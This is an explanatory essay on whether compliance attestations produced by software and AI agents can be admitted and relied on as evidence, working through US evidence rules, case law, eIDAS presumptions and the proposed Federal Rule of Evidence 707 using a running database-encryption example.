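# Whether Machine-Generated Compliance Attestations Can Carry Legal and Evidentiary Weight

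## What a compliance attestation is and what giving it weight means

A compliance attestation is a statement, made for others to rely on, that a firm, product or system met a stated requirement over a stated period. A manufacturer issues one when it declares that a product meets a safety standard. A cloud provider issues one when it tells customers that its security controls worked all year. A control is any procedure, manual or automated, that prevents or detects a breach of a requirement. Software now does much of the work behind attestations, gathering and testing the evidence and increasingly writing the conclusion. Some of this software consists of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide when to accept a machine-generated attestation, how much it proves, and who is responsible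 if it is false.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, places attestation at the end of a sequence. Someone selects material to examine, tests or inspects it, reviews whether that work was adequate, and decides whether it shows that the subject meets the requirement. Issuing the statement is a separate step after the decision. An automated pipeline can easily skip the review, running from test to signature without anyone checking whether the tests covered the right things. A note to the definition adds that an attestation does not "of itself" give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. Any legal force must come from elsewhere, such as a statute, a contract or a court's ruling.

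Software engineers use "attestation" in a narrower sense. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes remote attestation as a process in which one computer produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence, and another system (a bank's, say) decides whether to trust the first computer. The result may be useful evidence for a compliance attestation, but a firm can break the rules even when its computer is in a known good state.

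### Record, finding and statement

For example, a company's AI agent might check each night whether encryption is on for a customer database and whether only approved staff can open it. In July, the agent might issue a digitally signed statement that both controls worked from January to June. That statement has three layers.

| Part of the example | Layer |
|---|---|
| Log entry: the encryption setting read "on" at 2:00 a.m. on March 3 | Machine record |
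| Log entry: the accounts that could open the database at that moment | Machine record |
| "Every account on the list belonged to approved staff on March 3" | Machine finding |
| "Both controls worked from January to June", as the agent's conclusion from six months of nightly results | Machine finding |
| The signed July document, once the company adopts it as its own | Statement |

A machine record is data that a system logs without drawing a conclusion. A machine finding is a conclusion that software draws from records. Drawing it can require judgment, such as deciding whether a contractor whose approval ran out on March 1 still counts as approved staff on March 3. The half-year conclusion appears twice in the table in the same words, once as a finding and once as a statement. It becomes a statement when it has a signatory, meaning a person or organisation that adopts the attestation and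 can be held to it. The July document is a machine-generated attestation whether or not a person signed it, because the term covers any attestation whose conclusion software produced.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes nearly the same distinctions in a machine-readable format for security assessments. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* has separate places for observations with their evidence, findings that result from them, and attestations, which are the assessor's own assertions. It lists both human assessors and "continuous assessment tools" as authors of reports in this format. The format can also record who or what produced each observation or finding, including a person using a tool, according to NIST's *Class OriginActor*. The layers can therefore be kept separate in practice if the system's builder fills in the fields. They also depend on one another.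 Lula, a tool that writes this format, marks each finding "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". A diagram in its *Assessment Results* documentation shows one observation feeding two different findings, so one bad record can undermine both.

Accurate records do not guarantee a sound statement. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, gives almost the same database example. A tool may confirm that encryption is "enabled" for the databases it monitors, but someone still has to establish that it monitors the relevant ones. If an engineer copied the customer data into a second database in April, every nightly record would still be true, but the July statement would mislead its readers. A check that runs at 2:00 a.m. would also miss someone switching encryption off each morning and back on each evening. KPMG makes a similar point about protections that staff can turn on and off, and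 recommends looking for proof that they stayed on throughout the period. KPMG sells audits and has an interest in showing that tools fall short, but a check at one moment still cannot establish what happened during the rest of the period.

A requirement can also be too vague to attest to. *AT Section 101 Attest Engagements*, a standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires criteria to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. An accountant should decline the work if the criteria are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily reach similar measurements. "Encryption is on" is measurable but perhaps incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether backups are included. "Approved staff" means little until the company defines who can approve staff and how.

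### Three kinds of tool

How far to trust a finding depends partly on the kind of software that produced it. A fixed rule check compares a record with a condition that someone wrote in advance. For example, it might pass a record if the encryption setting is "on". The same input always gives the same result, so an opposing party can inspect the rule and run it again. However, any error in the rule is repeated each time the check runs.

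A statistical classifier sorts cases by patterns it has learned from examples. It might label each login to the database as ordinary or suspicious. It will get some wrong, and its owner can estimate how many through validation, either by testing the tool against known answers or by checking a sample of its results.

An AI agent reads documents and writes a judgment. To decide who counts as approved, it might read the access policy, the staff list and an email in which a manager approved a contractor's access. Testers can measure its error rate too, but that rate is harder to apply to new work. The agent may answer differently when it reads the same documents again, and a rate measured on one company's policies or one version of the model may not hold for another.

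Real systems mix the three. The agent in the example could answer the encryption question with a fixed rule check and the access question by reading emails. The July statement would then put two findings of quite different reliability under one signature.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, describe a fully automated "Inspector" that would judge whether an AI system complies with AI regulation. They leave open whether it should be a language model, a rule-based algorithm or a suite of tests. They worry most about false positives, findings of compliance where there is none, and warn that incomplete or outdated information will produce them. They therefore ask for a low false-positive rate, "i.e., high precision", but these are different quantities, which matters when reading a vendor's accuracy claims.

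Suppose a tool checks 1,000 databases against a rule, and 50 of them break it. The tool passes 940 of the 950 compliant databases and 5 of the 50 noncompliant ones.

- Precision, the share of passes that are correct, is 940/945, or 99.5%.
- Recall, the share of compliant databases that get a pass, is 940/950, or 98.9%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of non-compliant databases that get a pass, is 5/50, or 10%.

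A customer holding one of the passes cares mostly about precision, while a regulator trying to catch violators cares about the 10%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.5% without mentioning the 10%.

A tool's nightly accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of a six-month statement, whether or not its errors are independent. January to June has 181 nights in an ordinary year. If a tool is right on 99% of nights and its errors are independent, the chance that all 181 findings on one control are right is 0.99 to the power 181, or about 16%. Errors will often not be independent, because an agent that misreads the access policy in January will probably misread it in June as well.

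### A firm's own statement and an independent assessor's

ISO/IEC calls a firm's attestation to its own compliance a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the thing assessed. An outside consultant who performs internal audits on a firm's behalf is still doing first-party work, because the firm controls it. By the same reasoning, an attestation from the database company's agent is first-party even if an outside vendor built the agent. The popular term "self-certification" blurs this distinction, and Electropedia, an online technical dictionary, lists it as a term to avoid in its entry for *first-party attestation*.

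US accounting practice often produces both kinds of statement in one engagement. Under the PCAOB standard, a "responsible party" ordinarily asserts in writing that the subject meets the criteria, and an independent accountant gathers evidence and reports on it. The responsible party must accept responsibility for its assertion and may not base it solely on the accountant's procedures. This arrangement is meant to give readers two checks on the facts. If the company and the accountant both rely on the output of the same tool, the accountant's check adds much less than it appears to.

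This has become a concern for SOC 2 reports, in which certified public accountants (CPAs) examine the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider, keeps over its customers' data. Dozens of vendors sell software that collects evidence for these examinations. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that most of these vendors are not accounting firms and so cannot attest that the controls are effective. Some refer clients to firms that can, and the accountants quoted in the article worry that a few small firms may be signing very large numbers of near-identical reports. Those accountants compete with the firms they criticise, but the vendors' own slogans do promise speed.

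### The legal vocabulary

Courts use specific terms when deciding how to treat a document like the July statement. The definitions here follow US federal practice, as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025).

Authentication means showing the court that an item is what its proponent claims it is. The proponent needs only enough evidence to support that finding, and can supply it by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. A valid digital signature helps show that the July document came from the holder of the company's signing key and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show whether encryption was on.

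Admissibility is whether a court may consider the item at all. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable, which is a low bar, and relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it. Its probative weight is how much it then persuades the judge or jury, which the other side can still dispute.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement by a person, offered to prove that what it says is true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. If a compliance manager signs the July statement and the company offers it to prove that encryption was on, it is hearsay. It is not hearsay if a customer offers it against the company, because the federal definition leaves out a party's own statements, and those it has adopted, when an opponent offers them. The nightly log is harder to classify because the definition requires a person's assertion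 and no person made one; how courts handle such records is a separate question. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended the hearsay rule effective December 1, 2026, but the change concerns only the earlier statements of witnesses who testify.

A Lumen Learning textbook defines the burden of proof as one side's duty to prove a disputed claim or defence. This includes both producing some evidence on the point and persuading the judge or jury. A presumption is a rule that a fact is treated as proved unless the other side rebuts it. Suppose the database company sues a federal agency for payment under a contract that required encryption, and a federal statute requires courts to presume encryption from a valid attestation. The agency must then produce evidence that encryption was off. If it has none, the court treats encryption as proved. If it produces an engineer's April email admitting to an outage,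 the company must still persuade the judge or jury that encryption was on, because under the general federal rule for civil cases a presumption shifts only the duty to produce evidence. Where state law governs the claim, it also governs the presumption's effect, which may be larger.

### Four meanings of weight

Saying that an attestation "carries weight" can mean that a regulator accepts it as a filing, that a court admits it as evidence, that it persuades or raises a presumption, or that it exposes someone to liability if it is false. Any one of these can be true without the others.

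Acceptance is often the weakest kind of weight. A regulator's portal may accept the July statement because every field is complete and the signature is valid. The company has then met its duty to file, even though nobody has looked at the database. Private contracts work similarly. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a cheap SOC 2 report may fulfil the terms of a contract and still have obvious deficiencies that leave the client at risk.

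Likewise, an attestation that is admitted into evidence may still fail to persuade. A judge might admit the July statement, but the jury might give it no credit after an expert shows that the agent spent all of May checking a test copy of the database. Outside court, a customer's security team may find the statement convincing and sign a contract relying on it, even though a judge would exclude it as hearsay if the company later offered it as proof.

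Persuasion and presumption both affect whether the court finds the fact proved. Persuasion depends on how strong the evidence appears, while a presumption can establish the fact even if the judge privately doubts the attestation, as long as the other side produces no contrary evidence.

A statement can create liability even when it carries no other kind of weight. Suppose the regulator rejects the July filing and no court would treat it as proof of encryption. A customer who relied on it and lost data may still sue, offering the document to show that the company made the promise. The customer's case then depends mainly on the statement being false. Conversely, a court may admit the agent's nightly findings and believe them, even though nobody has adopted them as a statement they could be held liable for. The agent has no money or licence to lose, so a customer has to find a person or a company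 behind it. What the law demands of that signatory is a separate question from how good the evidence was.

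## How existing evidence rules and court rulings treat machine output

Suppose thieves copy the customer database in May, a customer sues, and the company wants to prove that encryption was on. It can offer the nightly log, the agent's findings and the signed July statement. US federal courts have no single test for such material. For each item, the judge considers authentication, then hearsay, and then whether the item amounts to an expert opinion, which needs proof of reliability.

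### Authentication

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, a judge needs to find only that a reasonable jury could conclude a log is genuine. The judge doesn't have to believe it is genuine, and the jury decides close cases.

Two of the rule's examples of how to meet the standard matter most for machine output. Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can identify the item. An engineer might testify that this is the file the logging server wrote. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result", so the engineer would also have to explain how the server reads the encryption setting and why its readings are right.

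The accuracy requirement is strange in a rule about authentication, which normally concerns identity. For example, a witness who authenticates a letter by recognising the handwriting doesn't vouch for its contents. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal 901(b)(9) for roughly this reason, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments to the federal rules, conceded that the provision is "an odd fit" but declined to drop it without studying what else depends on it.

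The essay also reports a search of two commercial databases for federal opinions issued between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026, which found only 19 that discuss authentication under 901(b)(9). The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them. In the other seven, courts excluded it or concluded that it should have been excluded. The party offering the evidence relied on 901(b)(9) in just two cases. The judge or the opposing party raised the provision in the other 17, and the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible in ten of those. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mention the obvious alternative, testimony from a witness with knowledge.

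Two of the rejections are directly relevant to compliance evidence because the proponent had a certificate in both. A Mississippi court held that the certifications for data on a UPS truck's movements, which did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded the data, were not enough. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that had allegedly been decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to admit them as a category because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its papers, later noted that the judge had arguably mistaken a question of reliability for one of authenticity. That may be right, but a company certifying its log should still expect some judges to want accuracy addressed.

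Other judges ask for less. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered location data from an Apple AirTag that postal investigators had used to track missing mail. The witness was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device", and the Texas Law Review essay cites the case as an example of electronic evidence being admitted without an expert.

The 19 written opinions show how judges reason when someone contests a machine record, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often courts admit such records. Judges don't write opinions about logs that both sides accept, so the sample consists mostly of disputes, and the essay acknowledges that it leaves out many uses of the rule. Even if the 19 were a random draw, 12 admissions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Only *Gogic* involved evidence that AI had helped to produce, and the essay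 describes no case about a compliance report.

### Certificates in place of a witness

Bringing an engineer to court to identify a log file costs money, often for no purpose. At the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked classified files to WikiLeaks, the judge would admit an archived web page only if a records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to authenticate it. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the journal Judicature, uses the episode to explain why the federal rules now accept written certificates for electronic records. Three provisions of Rule 902 matter here:

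- Under 902(11), a custodian or other qualified person certifies that a record meets the main conditions for a business record.
- Under 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result.
- Under 902(14), a qualified person certifies that copied data match the original. The usual method is to compare hash values, which are numbers computed from a file's contents. If the values are the same, the files are almost certainly identical.

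The proponent must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record and certificate. In one of the article's examples, which is close to the database company's situation, a web server automatically logs every connection, and the owner of a hacked site wants to prove which internet address the attack came from. A website expert certifies how the log works and that the exhibit is an accurate copy of it. If the opponent doesn't dispute the process in time, the expert doesn't have to come to court to authenticate the log.

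An AI agent could draft such a certificate, but a qualified person has to make it, normally under penalty of perjury. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, which contains the drafting committee's notes on 902(13) and 902(14), gives the example of a certified spreadsheet. The opponent can still object that the information in it is unreliable, because authentication "establishes only that the output came from the computer". This is hard to reconcile with 902(13), which requires a system that produces accurate results. The practical reading is that the certificate must address accuracy to be valid but doesn't settle whether the output is accurate.

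Hash values have a similar limit. If an employee edits the log on June 1 and a technician copies it on June 2, the hashes of the log and the copy will still match.

Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* also warns against using the certificate as a "Trojan Horse" for a witness's interpretation of the result. The company's engineer can certify that the log came from a working system. But an added paragraph explaining that the log proves compliance would be testimony, which the engineer would have to give in court.

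### Why a machine's statement is not hearsay

Courts have taken literally the requirement that hearsay be a *person's* assertion.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), police sent a driver's blood to a military laboratory, where three technicians ran it through a chromatograph, a machine that separates and measures chemicals. The instruments printed about 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, who had neither seen the blood nor run the tests, testified from the printouts that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. The defendant argued that the printouts were the technicians' out-of-court statements. Judge Niemeyer, writing for a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, rejected this argument because the result came only from the machine, not from a person. The technicians had never observed PCP in the blood and could only have pointed to the same printout the director had, so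 cross-examining them about the result would have been pointless.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for a map. A man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. An agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a GPS device, and prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, clearly north of the border. In *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, Judge Kozinski (2015) accepted that the tack asserts that the marked spot has those coordinates. But he reasoned that the program made the assertion, because a person only typed in the numbers and the program worked out where to put the tack.

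Google Earth also lets users place a tack by hand and give it any label, which Kozinski compared to drawing an X on a paper map and writing "hidden treasure" beside it. A tack made this way is ordinary hearsay. The trial record didn't show whether the prosecutors had placed their tack by hand or the program had generated it, so the appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack.

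It remains open to argument how much human involvement makes a machine's output a person's statement. The dissenting judge in *Washington*, M. Blane Michael, would have treated computer output as the machine's own only when it involved no human "assistance or input". In his view, the results were the technicians' statements because the technicians had helped to produce them. The majority replied that a chromatograph differs from a typewriter because it derives its data from the sample, regardless of what the operator thinks. The majority's position is stronger, because every machine needs some human input, if only to switch it on. A more useful test is whether the person or the program supplied the fact in dispute. If an employee types "approved" beside a contractor's name and the software later prints it, the assertion is still the employee's.

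Neither ruling establishes that machine output is trustworthy. A machine can malfunction, and someone can tamper with it or give it the wrong blood sample. Both courts treated these as authentication issues and said that the proponent must show that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated and that its inputs are right. But neither defendant had raised an authentication objection, so neither court had to decide how much proof of reliability would be enough.

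A compliance manager's written opinion that access was properly controlled is hearsay when the company offers it. By this reasoning, the same statement from an AI agent is not hearsay if no person adopts it, even though the customer cannot cross-examine either the document or the software. The hearsay rule therefore does little to filter an agent's conclusions, so courts must use other rules to do so.

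### Business records

Many records combine machine data with things people wrote. The human parts need an exception to the hearsay rule, usually Rule 803(6), which covers records of a regularly conducted activity. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian's testimony or a certification can establish these conditions. The judge will still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy. The exception covers opinions and diagnoses as well as facts.

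According to a U.S. Department of Justice manual, many courts have put computer records in general under the business records exception to the hearsay rule. Whether a judge calls something a business record or not hearsay at all makes little difference for a routine log, but it can matter a great deal for text that a person entered. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), discussed in *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time*, prosecutors offered Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. The Third Circuit accepted that description for the accounts, dates and times, but not for the contents, because Facebook neither verified what users wrote nor relied on it.

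The same reasoning would apply to a company that sells compliance software. It can certify that a customer's employee ticked "quarterly access review complete" at 4:10 p.m. on March 31, but it doesn't know whether the review happened.

### Expert opinions

Rule 702 governs conclusions that require specialised knowledge. The proponent must persuade the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and reflects reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If the judge thinks the method is probably unreliable, the judge must exclude the opinion. This test is much harder to meet than authentication, where a judge may still have to let the jury consider a document that the judge thinks is probably a forgery.

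Experts have already lost under standards like this because they relied on software they couldn't explain. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reproduced an account of two such cases in its meeting papers. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert in Delaware scored patents with an AI-powered tool. He understood how it calculated a score, but he weighted its input factors equally without any reason connecting them to a patent's value, and the court excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York state court had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but couldn't recall his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge tried one prompt several times and got a different figure each time.

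The Ninth Circuit's experiment with Google Earth worked because the program gave the same answer when the judges ran it again. A check that applies fixed rules would pass that test, but an agent might not, and its owner would then need other proof, such as a measured error rate.

Rule 702 is written for witnesses, so its text doesn't clearly require the judge to apply it when the company submits an agent's conclusion without calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) treats the issue as one of reliability rather than authenticity. The committee's draft Rule 707, still under revision in 2026, would close this gap. For now, a customer would have to argue that the agent's conclusion is in effect expert opinion, or rely on the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9).

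### Criminal trials

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Prosecutors therefore can't introduce a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless its author testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. This limit on certificates doesn't apply in civil cases.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the analysts had to testify. It distinguished a clerk who certifies that a copy of an existing record is genuine from an analyst who creates a new record as evidence against the accused. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* recounts that lower courts have used this distinction to keep accepting certificates under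 Rule 902(11). The committee expected it to protect Rule 902(13) certificates too.

*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) involved a machine more directly. An analyst measured a driver's blood alcohol with a gas chromatograph and signed a report, but prosecutors called a colleague to testify who had not watched the test. The state court allowed this, reasoning that the analyst had merely copied down the machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed because the analyst had also made claims of his own, certifying that the sample arrived with its seal intact, that he had followed the protocol, and that nothing had affected the validity of the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote was necessary to the majority, wrote separately that the case did not involve raw machine output on its own, so the decision does not rule out the approach in *Washington*.

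Prosecutors then tried having a second expert give an independent opinion based on the first expert's work. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. If the statements are also testimonial, the absent analyst must be available for questioning. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many lower courts now bar experts from relying on a testimonial report at all, which conflicts with Rule 703, the rule that lets experts base opinions on inadmissible material.

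Suppose prosecutors charge the database company's security chief with lying to a federal agency about encryption. A custodian's certificate can authenticate the nightly log. If a government analyst scanned the company's systems during the investigation, the scanner's raw output may also be admitted without the analyst's testimony, under the reasoning in *Washington*. But the analyst's signed report that "the controls failed from March to May" requires that testimony. So do the analyst's assurances that the scanner was properly configured and pointed at the right database, which correspond to the intact seal in *Bullcoming*. If an AI agent wrote the report, there would be no human author of its conclusion to call as a witness, but prosecutors would still need someone to prove what the agent had examined.

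### Official certificates and sealed data

IRS Form 4340, a certified summary of a taxpayer's account that the agency draws from its computer records, carries much more weight in court than any of the above. Courts treat it as presumptive proof that the IRS made a valid assessment (a formal record of a tax debt). The First Circuit did so in *Geiselman v. United States* (1992), and the Ninth Circuit accepted the form as proof of assessment in *Hughes v. United States* the same year. A taxpayer will lose if they object only that the form came from a computer, or that the IRS hasn't produced the documents behind it, without evidence that something went wrong.

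Courts' treatment of Form 4340 does not show that they will presume any certified computer summary to be true. Under federal tax law, the IRS makes an assessment by recording it in its own office, so the record and the fact it proves are almost the same thing. The form is also a public record of an office's own activities, for which Rule 803(8) has a separate hearsay exception. Courts also presume that the amount assessed is correct, but that presumption comes from tax law and would exist even if the IRS kept its books on paper. Whether encryption was on, unlike whether a tax was assessed, does not depend on what anyone wrote down. The closest equivalent to Form 4340 in compliance work would be a regulator's certificate that the company filed its report on June 30, which would be little evidence that the report was true.

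The European Union has created presumptions for private electronic documents too, in a 2014 regulation known as eIDAS. An electronic seal is an organisation's counterpart to a personal signature. A "qualified" seal requires a certificate from an officially supervised provider and a device that meets set security standards. Under Article 35, courts presume that data under such a seal are intact and that their stated origin is correct. Under Article 41, they presume that the date and time on a qualified time stamp are accurate and that the data bound to it are intact. A 2024 amendment extended the approach to qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries courts presume to be intact and in the right order.

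These presumptions would help the database company in a European court. If it sealed and time-stamped each night's log entry, a customer who alleged that the company wrote the whole log in July would have to rebut the presumption that the entries' dates are correct. None of the presumptions covers whether an entry is true. Suppose a software bug makes the monitoring tool read "on" when encryption is off, and the company seals and time-stamps that entry at 2:00 a.m. on March 3. A court will correctly presume that the entry came from the company, dates from that time and has not been changed since, but the entry will still be wrong about the encryption. English law comes closer to presuming accuracy because it presumes that computers work properly.

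### The database example, layer by layer

The nightly log is the easy part to admit. An engineer signs a Rule 902(13) certificate describing how the monitoring tool reads the setting, and a Rule 902(14) certificate can authenticate the copy made for trial. The encryption reading is not hearsay, because no person asserted it. The company could also replace the 181 nightly entries with a chart stating "Encryption on at 2:00 a.m. on 181 of 181 nights." Rule 1006 allows such a summary if the records are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, the records themselves are admissible, and the other side can inspect them.

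The finding that every account belonged to approved staff on March 3 is harder, because it mixes sources. The list of accounts comes from the machine, but the list of approved staff comes from people, so it needs its own hearsay exception, probably the one for business records. An email in which a manager grants a contractor access is itself the approval, so the company can offer it to show that approval happened, but a later email in which someone recalls the approval is hearsay. If the court admits both lists and a fixed rule compares them, the comparison is much like the Google Earth tack. If an agent had to interpret the access policy first, the comparison starts to look like an expert opinion.

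According to the Texas Law Review essay, a federal judge in New York suggested in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021) that the government would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output but not the underlying data.

"Both controls worked from January to June" is an even broader claim. Someone has to account for the hours between the nightly checks and for any database the tool didn't watch, and the company has to defend its definition of "worked". An ordinary employee can't fill these gaps by vouching for the software, because Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. The company will need an expert who can explain how the agent reached its conclusion and how often it gets such conclusions wrong. It may well be simpler for that expert to examine the log, give her own opinion and leave out the agent's conclusion. A confident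 statement from a machine could also mislead the jury, and Rule 403 allows the judge to exclude it if that danger substantially outweighs its probative value.

That leaves the signed July statement, which the company will probably call a business record to get past the hearsay rule. The customer will object that the company wrote it to protect itself in such disputes, and *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) is good authority for that objection. In that case, a train engineer gave his employer a statement two days after his train hit a car at a crossing, and he died before the trial. The railroad argued that it took such statements routinely, but the Supreme Court excluded this one because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". The committee notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* likewise treat the absence of a litigation motive as a common sign that an old document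 is reliable.

The objection is too broad if it covers every compliance report, because companies write nearly all of them, and many invoices, knowing that a regulator or a court might read them. The engineer in *Palmer* was describing a particular accident for which his employer might have to pay. A statement is a much more ordinary business record if the company issues it every July in the same form and its managers use it to decide which systems to fix. The objection becomes strong if the company discovered the theft in June or had never issued such a statement before.

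The July statement has weaknesses that don't depend on motive. Rule 803(6) requires a record made at or near the time of the event, and the statement came months after January. The information must also come from "someone with knowledge". A manager who signed whatever the agent produced may have had no such knowledge, and an agent may not count as "someone". The company could point to the nightly log as the timely source, but it would then be relying mainly on the log rather than the statement.

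A litigation motive wouldn't make the machine output itself inadmissible. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* argues that a chromatograph's report is admissible even if the laboratory ran the test for a trial, because the machine's output is still not hearsay. That argument is convincing for a blood sample with a documented chain of custody, but less so if the company's lawyers rerun the agent in September on databases they have chosen and keep the run with the best result. The output would still not be hearsay, so the customer would have to challenge the choice of databases and demand the results of the other runs.

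## Proposed rules for evidence produced by AI

If the database company calls an outside auditor to testify that both controls worked from January to June, it must show under Rule 702 that the auditor's method was reliable. If it offers its AI agent's conclusion without an expert, that rule may not apply. An employee could testify that she ran the tool and describe what it printed, or an engineer could sign a Rule 902(13) certificate, and the judge might never ask how often the agent is wrong.

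Judge Furman (2026) explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The committee, which Furman chairs, considered changing Rule 702 instead. It decided against this because an amendment to that rule had taken effect only in 2023 and a provision about machines would be out of place in a rule about experts in general. In the committee's meeting papers, its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, argues for a new rule on the grounds that courts already demand proof that an AI tool is reliable when an expert relies on it, so they should demand the same proof when there is no expert.

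### Two drafts of Rule 707

The committee released its first version for public comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. Both versions apply only if a party offers machine-generated output without an expert witness and Rule 702 would govern the same conclusion if a human witness gave it.

| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence" |
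| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| Reliability test | Refers to the standards in Rule 702 | Writes out the same standards |
| Expert to show reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, with an exception for other proof |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the accompanying Note | A condition of admission |

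The committee changed "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" mainly to exclude things like faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents. The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is still broad. A program that locks an account whenever an employee's approval expires arguably makes such a decision, even though it only follows a rule written by a person.

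The committee's biggest remaining question was whether to require an expert. Capra prepared three versions of the rule. One required an expert to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, whom the other side could cross-examine. That would have made Rule 707 nearly pointless, because Rule 702 already applies when an expert testifies. Members preferred the third, a compromise that is now in the redraft. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. The draft Committee Note, a commentary that would accompany the rule, gives an example of such proof: convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

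Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has helped to develop the rule, pointed out that "provide" need not mean "call to testify". An expert could satisfy the judge with an affidavit and never appear before the jury. The jury would then hear the agent's conclusion, and the opposing party would have nobody to cross-examine about it. The draft Note recognises this problem and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

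### What the company would have to show about its agent

The redraft would not cover most of the nightly log. An entry reading "encryption on" records a setting, which isn't an expert opinion. The finding that every account belonged to approved staff would probably fall outside the rule too if the software merely compared two lists, since any employee could do that. The rule's reach is less clear if the agent had to decide whether the access policy covered a contractor whose approval had run out. The half-year conclusion almost certainly falls under the rule, because a person who testified that both controls had worked for six months would be giving an auditor's opinion.

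A manager's signature shouldn't exempt an AI agent's conclusion from the rule. The draft Note applies the rule to AI output introduced through an ordinary witness, such as a technician who enters a question and prints the answer. A manager who signs the agent's conclusion without checking it is in much the same position. The signed statement would also face the same hearsay objections as it does now.

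The company would have to satisfy the same test that Rule 702 sets for an expert's opinion. In applying it, the draft Note expects judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the inputs are good enough for a valid output, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
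- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether such evaluators and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

For the database agent, the inputs include a complete list of the databases that held customer data, the log for all 181 nights, and the access policy in force on each date. If the agent had no record of a second copy of the data, its conclusion rests on insufficient facts, even if its reasoning is sound.

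The vendor's advertised accuracy would probably not be enough for validation. A test on encryption settings reveals little about how well the agent reads access policies. The company would want a study that used policies like its own, with the right answers worked out independently by people, and that reported how often the agent marked a failed control as passing. The study should also have tested the version of the agent that ran from January to June.

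Many companies may fail at record-keeping. To let the customer reproduce the July conclusion, the company needs to keep the model version, the instructions, the documents that the agent read and the output of every run, including unfavorable ones. If the vendor retires the model in September, it may be impossible to repeat the work. Access for outside evaluators could also depend on the vendor, so a company that expects to need the evidence in court should address this in its contract with the vendor.

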